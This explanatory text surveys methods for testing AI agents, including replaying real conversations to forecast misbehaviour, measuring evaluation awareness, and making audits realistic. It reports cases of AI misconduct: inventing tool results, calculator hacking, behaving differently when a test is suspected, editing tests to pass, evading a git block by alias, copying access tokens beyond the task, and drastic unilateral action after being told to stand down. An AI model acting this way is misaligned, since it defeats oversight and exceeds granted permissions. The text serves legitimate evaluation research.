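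Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of conversations one month and 70% the next, after both the agent and the testers have changed. The agent may have got worse, or the testers may have got better at making it fail. To find out, the developer has to run each version of the agent with each version of the testers.

| | Old testers | New testers |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 60% |
| New agent | 84% | 70% |

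The new agent scores 4 points higher than the old one with the old testers and 10 points higher with the new testers. The new testers are also harder, lowering the old agent's score by 20 points and the new agent's by 14. There is no single correct way to divide the overall 10-point fall between the change in agent and the change in testers, because the effect of the new testers depends on which agent they face.

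Running the old agent again may be impractical, so an easier precaution is to keep a *frozen reference set* of testers that never changes. Developers test each new agent against both this set and the current testers. A score that rises against the frozen set but falls against the current testers suggests that the testers have become stronger, while a fall against both suggests that the agent has become worse. Freezing a tester means saving its model, prompt and settings, along with the tasks and the mock software. A company that hosts the model may change or withdraw it, so a model that the developer can store is safer.

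A frozen set gets less useful as it ages, because customers change and developers may tune the agent to those testers until nearly every run succeeds. When a developer replaces the set, she can run the same agents with both the old and new sets to relate the old scores to the new ones. She needs more than one agent for this because a change of testers can affect agents differently. In the table above, the same change lowered one agent's score by 20 points and the other's by 14.

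Old testers are also worth keeping in the training population. A tester that learns a new way to defeat the agent may stop using an earlier one, and the agent may then lose its defence against the earlier one. Strouse and colleagues mention that researchers on competitive games train with past opponents to avoid cycling through the same strategies in this way.

### Four kinds of tester compared

No experiment ran every kind of tester on the same agent, so the following comparison is an inference from their separate results. "Co-trained" means the tester and the agent learned together.

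| | Scripted | Imitates real users | Seeks failures | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Cases that somebody thought of | Good for common behaviour, poor for rare behaviour | Good for one agent's weaknesses, poor for everything else | Narrow, because the two sides adapt to each other |
| **Repeatability** | High, and exact if the script leaves nothing to chance | Good for averages, if the model stays fixed | Good for a saved tester, but a new search may find different failures | Good for a saved tester, but new training may produce different habits |
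| **Comparability over time** | High until the product changes | High with a fixed model, but real users may change | Low, because each agent needs its own search | Very low, unless the developer saves both sides |
| **Diagnosing a failure** | Easy, because the engineer knows what each step was for | Harder, because the simulated user may be at fault | Harder, because odd wording may have caused the failure | Hardest, because the two may rely on habits nobody else understands |
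| **Cost** | Staff time to write and update, then cheap to run | Real conversations and training, then moderate | Many conversations for every agent tested | Training for both sides, repeated for every agent |
| **What a score means** | Share of known cases the agent handles | Estimated success in use, if a comparison with people supports it | Resistance to a search of a given length | How well these two work together |

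The first row depends on both the kind of tester and how the developer builds the population. On their own, agents trained by self-play are poor partners for people, but fictitious co-play made them useful by training them separately, saving them at several skill levels and then freezing them. Scripts can also cover more than one fixed path, as the agenda-based users did by drawing their goals and replies at random.

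The repeatability row describes only the tester. The agent's own replies still vary, so even a scripted test needs several runs.

It is practical to use more than one kind of tester because they require resources at different times. A search for failures takes too many resources to repeat after every small change to the code. But once it has found that an agent reports a return it never submitted, an engineer can write a short script in which a customer asks for a return, and check the database afterwards. That script uses few enough resources to run on every later version.

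## Replaying recorded users, and whether the agent recognises a test

Scripted and learned testers both have to produce the user's messages. A developer who has records of real people using an earlier model can reuse their messages instead.

OpenAI replays real conversations before a release, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. She keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discards the rest. The part she keeps is the *prefix*.
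2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A language model grades every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a particular fault is the forecast of how common that fault will be after release.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

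The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some involved writing content the model should refuse to write, such as extremist propaganda, and others involved dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. They left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so these forecasts mostly concern ordinary chat.

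### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

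Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong concern extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. In the other 10 cases, replay was right 9 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

Replay can also forecast how often a fault will occur. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well because some faults are many times as common as others in every release.

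A forecast that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score over all 20 was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer can't know beforehand which ones they will be. Replay did better in only three of the nine categories that changed less.

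The next table shows two useful forecasts and two bad ones, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

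In *calculator hacking*, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. The rate of this behaviour tripled to 21 times the forecast, which had predicted a decrease. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made replay look worse. The final figures are therefore not strictly forecasts, but they don't seem to overstate how well the method works.

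The audit in step 3 has less evidence behind it. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. However, the researchers checked this after the release, and only for one fairly common fault.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r_{5.4\to5.2}$ be the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, $r_{5.4\to5.4}$ the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and $r_{5.4}$ the rate in real use. Then

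$$\frac{r_{5.4\to5.2}}{r_{5.4}}=\frac{r_{5.4\to5.2}}{r_{5.4\to5.4}}\times\frac{r_{5.4\to5.4}}{r_{5.4}}$$

The first fraction on the right measures the effect of using old conversations. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, and would be 1 in a perfect replay. If one is 2 and the other is 1/2, the errors cancel and the forecast looks perfect.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with a different pipeline from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, which is why OpenAI used its tool simulator for coding agents.

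More recent prefixes might reduce the other part of the error. The typical fault's rate varied more from week to week with one model than between that model and the next.

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have its records, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

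Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models. For each fault, they ranked the models by WildChat replay and by real use, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, though, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, so this public data provides some evidence about chatbots but very little about agents.

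### What a recorded user can't do

Recorded users, like recorded telephone callers, can't react to the new model. If the model asks something the old assistant didn't, the next recorded message no longer fits, so the replay has to stop after one reply.

This may not matter much for counting faults in single replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. But whether a customer gets her refund depends on the whole conversation, so one-reply replay can't estimate a customer-service agent's success rate. The prefix also contains the old model's questions and mistakes, so replay can't show whether a new model would have asked for the order number at the start.

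Rare faults are the other difficulty. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

If a fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30 million conversations, 23 times the number in the whole study. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

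Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. These weights are easier to get right than weights for invented customers, because the developer chose the probability of drawing each recorded conversation. Weighting doesn't help with faults that depend on a new tool or a new use, because the old conversations don't include that tool or use.

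### Recognising a test and acting on it

Another advantage of replay is that the agent is less likely to notice that it is in a test. *Evaluation awareness*, an agent's ability or tendency to recognise a test, can bias results if the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

Let $a_{\text{test}}$ be the share of test runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, and $a_{\text{use}}$ the share of real conversations in which it wrongly believes so. Let $m_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. If the same belief leads to the same conduct in both settings, the test understates misbehaviour in use by

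$$(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})\,(m_0-m_1)$$

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. Its misbehaviour rate is then 2.8% in the test and about 9.6% in use. Recognising tests causes no bias if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects one. The bias can also go the other way, since an agent that cheats more when it expects a program to grade its work will look worse in the test than in use.

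Williams and colleagues used three measures of test awareness in GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. For the other two, a monitor read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The monitor looked for statements that the model was in a test of its alignment, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the model.

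| Conversations | Detector calls them tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 100.0% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

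The detector identified 98.9% to 100% of each type of conventional test. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The comparison didn't include a simulated-customer test such as τ-bench, which has no exam format, so these figures don't show how easily an agent recognises that kind of test.

The AIME row shows that the model almost always knew a competition problem was a test when asked directly, but hardly ever reasoned about grading while solving one. The 26.8% for scheming tests combines 15 tests and is pulled up by one, about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the runs and had a rate of 44%. The rates for the other 14 ranged from 0% to 14%.

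A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about models from OpenAI, reports a rate of 2% for an early version and 20.6% for a late version from the same training run.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In the OpenAI study, a monitor rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's stated awareness had affected its decisions. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and below 0.001 in real use. The monitor read only the model's own account, which may leave out what actually influenced it. Better evidence would come from making the same test more realistic and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

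### What gives a simulated user away

Much of the work on realism concerns Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic (*Petri*, 2025). A language model called the *auditor* receives a short description of a scenario, the *seed instruction*, then plays the user and writes the replies of any tools. A second model, the judge, scores the finished conversation for misbehaviour by the agent under test. Petri's simulated user therefore looks for faults, like the testers trained to make an agent fail. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

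Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that can make a model suspect a test. Some belong to the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Others belong to the environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly, tools that contradict each other, or an obviously planted temptation. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting, and Anthropic revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

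A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its mentions of being tested misses some cases. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses the *realism win rate*, the share of pairs in which a judge picks an audit as more realistic than a real conversation. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge can't tell them apart. Comparing pairs is safer than asking about one conversation, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes confidently labelled real conversations as tests.

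In the audits, a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug without changing the project's tests. One of the tests is impossible to pass, and the audit checks whether the agent cheats by editing it. The realism win rate was 4.6% with the ordinary auditor and 32.8% when the auditor could copy real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

Kissane and colleagues also examined the judge's reasons in one scenario. Real materials greatly reduced complaints that the conversation was "too clean", and also reduced complaints about unrealistic users and artificial pressure. Complaints about inconsistent tool replies rose slightly, probably because a real project is harder for the auditor to keep track of. In ordinary chats, which have no code to copy, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages barely helped.

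In one of the few direct tests of whether recognising a test affects conduct, making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But the judge still recognised about two thirds of the more realistic audits, failing on only 32.8%. A model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested would have given the same result.

Some scenarios look like tests however realistically the auditor acts. In a scenario where the agent learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding real materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that contained harmful requests. An agent may therefore treat a real harmful request as a test, which would make $a_{\text{use}}$ larger in the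 conversations that matter most for safety.

### More realistic audits are also different audits

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's auditor more convincing by having it revise every message. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the agent under test criticises each one, and the auditor rewrites them. After two rounds of criticism and rewriting, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

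| Agent under test | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With revised messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The judge in each row is another copy of the agent under test. This is a suitable way to check whether that agent could recognise the test, but it makes the rows hard to compare, since a low figure may just reflect a judge that is better at spotting tests. Some of the improvement may also come from fitting the messages to what one model rates as realistic.

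A second method, DISH, runs the agent inside the software that coding agents use in practice, such as Claude Code. It raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate in coding audits from 9% to 21%. The four other agents, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 2% to 3%. Combining DISH with revised messages worked better than either alone for every agent.

With revised messages, the judge's score for worrying behaviour rose for three of the agents and fell for GPT-5.5. The revisions also changed what happened in the audits, so the shifts in score may not be due to the agents' awareness of being tested. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along with harmful requests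 hidden in routine work, though it had refused the same requests when the auditor made them openly.

Anthropic found a similar effect with Petri 2.0. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the more realistic version, and the transcripts suggested that some had missed the temptation among the ordinary material around it. A lower rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that the test failed to create the intended situation.

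Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits, which had 235 turns spread over several attempts instead of 30. The worst of these attempts showed more serious misbehaviour than the revised audits but looked much less realistic. A developer searching for faults may prefer the long audits, while one who suspects the agent behaves well only in tests may prefer the revised ones.

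Audit scores can also agree for reasons other than realism. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by replaying WildChat conversations and compared the result with a published ranking based on Petri. The two agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, although most WildChat conversations are brief and harmless. Both methods may measure something that matters in any setting. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, may account for much of Petri's overall score. In that case, the agreement provides little evidence about the rare, dangerous behaviour that Petri was built to find.

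### Real beginnings with simulated continuations

*System cards*, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, now report faults found in use as well as in tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) gives several examples from 2026. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on the program `git` by calling it under another name. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a job that it had only been asked to keep running. Anthropic and OpenAI found such cases by monitoring internal use of their models. The Mythos 5 card also describes audits that begin from real internal coding sessions.

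Lim and Neo built a public version of those audits that combines a recorded user with a simulated one. They cut 100 real coding sessions at a suitable point, and an auditor then continued as the user for up to three exchanges, steering towards one of three situations. In one, the agent can't upload its work with its own password, and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. Unlike a recording, the auditor can respond to what the agent does.

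With three agents, this gave 900 audits. A judge compared 90 of them with other real sessions, and their realism win rate was 0.42. The original sessions scored 0.43 against the same set, so 0.43 is the realistic target. Audits that Petri invented from scratch for the same situations scored 0.29. In 5 of the 900 audits, the agent's text suggested it might be in a test, compared with 1 of the 100 original sessions. For example, Kimi K3 wrote that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism".

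The close match in realism may be due in large part to the real beginnings, since 92% of the variation in the scores came from which session the audit used. The judge read each session from the start, so it might have overlooked an unconvincing ending after many genuine messages. A stricter check would show the judge the real and simulated endings of the same session side by side, as OpenAI did with its simulated tools.
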